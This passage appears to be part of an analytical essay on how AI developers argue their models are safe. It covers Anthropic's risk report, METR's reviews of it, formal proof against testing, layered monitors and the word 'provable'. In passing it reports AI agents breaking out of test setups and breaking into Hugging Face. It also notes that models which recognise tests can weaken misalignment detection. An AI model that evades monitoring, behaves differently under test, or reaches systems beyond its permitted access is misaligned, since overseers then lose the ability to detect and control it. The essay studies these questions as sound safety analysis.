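Anthropic's August report comes closer to a full safety case. Anthropic splits its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the finished models. The arguments are less independent than they look, because the first and last both depend on people being able to detect misalignment. A model that recognises tests would weaken both.

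Three METR researchers examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

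METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

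Supporters of proof can cite these reviews. If the main reason to trust a model is that it can't do much harm, that reason will disappear as models improve, and it could never apply to a superintelligence. METR's agreement in May also rested partly on the lack of public reports, since the model's release, that it could automate a key field of research. The developer of a superintelligence can't count on being able to wait for such evidence. Resolution's case for confidence in advance rests on a similar worry.

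People who favour testing and monitoring can answer that outside reviewers found real errors without a formal proof. Clark thinks surprising failures in today's systems are more or less tolerable because the industry can observe and work on them, though he doesn't expect that to be enough for long. A proof about Claude's behaviour might also not have helped with the four break-ins if it had assumed, as the tests did, that there was no internet connection.

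A different proof, about whether a machine could reach the internet, might have helped, though. That is a precise question about how engineers have set up the network, and cloud-computing companies already use automated reasoning to answer such questions.

Safety cases have their own weakness, because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. A proof checker would not have made that mistake, but it could have accepted a proof based on the assumption that the plane's fuel system was sound.

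### Could proved systems compete in time?

Dalrymple and colleagues think guaranteed safe systems could remain competitive with those that have no guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds disagrees in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He thinks people should use verified software wherever it performs better, but they would still have to deal with the risks of learned systems for everything else.

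He also doubts that the world could stop at safe tools. Even if an AI only answers questions, somebody will ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and then put that request in a loop. Those few lines of code turn the tool into an agent. Tegmark and Omohundro would reply that their hardware wouldn't run the loop without a proof of safety, but somebody could still run it on other hardware.

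AI's progress in writing proofs helps the case made by Dalrymple and colleagues, though their approach also needs world models. ARIA cancelled its planned test of a controller with proven limits, so the best evidence on whether such controllers are competitive is still missing.

Companies will accept some loss. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company can make up for monitoring by buying more computers, but that won't make up for a gatekeeper that turns away most of its customers.

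### Are partial guarantees worth having?

Almost everyone in this dispute, including Hatfield-Dodds, ARIA, Tegmark and Omohundro, wants verified software for narrow uses. They disagree about how much such software would contribute to the safety of advanced AI.

The nuclear example suggests that verified components could contribute more to safety than their small size implies. Layers of protection multiply each other's effect only if they fail for different reasons. Two AI monitors trained on similar data may both miss the same trick, but a small verified program that blocks all outgoing connections will block them whatever the AI writes. Suppose each monitor misses one attack in 100. If they always miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. If a verified barrier fails for unrelated reasons one time in 100, adding it to a single monitor cuts the rate of missed attacks to one in 10,000. The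 barrier would still not stop the AI from giving dangerous advice.

### Does the word "provable" mislead?

Critics also worry that people will hear "provably safe" and stop asking about the proof's assumptions. MIRI's staff avoided the term "provably friendly" for that reason. Cryptographers have had the same argument about "provable security", a term Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised in 2004 because it can suggest a certainty that the theorems don't provide.

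RESI's founders propose to state their assumptions, and they could reply that this solves the problem. A good theorem lists its assumptions, which makes it easier to challenge than a vague promise. This is a fair answer for experts, who will read the list. But customers and ministers may notice only the word "provable", and a company selling a product would have little reason to correct them.

Numerical risk estimates can mislead in the same way. In 1975 a large American study of reactor safety compared the risk to the public from 100 nuclear plants with the risk from meteorites. Reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. Regulators still came to rely more on the study's method, partly because the study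 had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which contributed to the accident.

### Is lack of proof a reason not to build?

Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to treating proof as the right standard, since they call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. But Tegmark has also supported a less demanding condition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Scientists could reach that agreement without a proof. Russell also signed the statement and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden on developers to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety once the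 system passes some threshold of risk or capability.

The main reply from industry concerns competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company raises standards for everyone by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He says this works much better when the company is at the frontier. When the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

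He may be right that a careful company loses influence if it stops alone, but that is a reason to accept a risk, not evidence that the risk is small. Every company in the race could make the same argument, regardless of its safety case.

An agreement that bound all the companies would weaken the argument. OpenAI has proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify where the threshold lies or what would count as passing.

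A rule of "no proof, no superintelligence" would currently amount to a ban, because nobody can write down what the proof would have to show. Some of its supporters might be content with that. A rule modelled on nuclear licensing would require less: a numerical limit, an argument that outsiders have checked, and a regulator who can refuse a licence. Judging by METR's reviews, the developers' current arguments would fail to meet even this standard if their models were much more capable.
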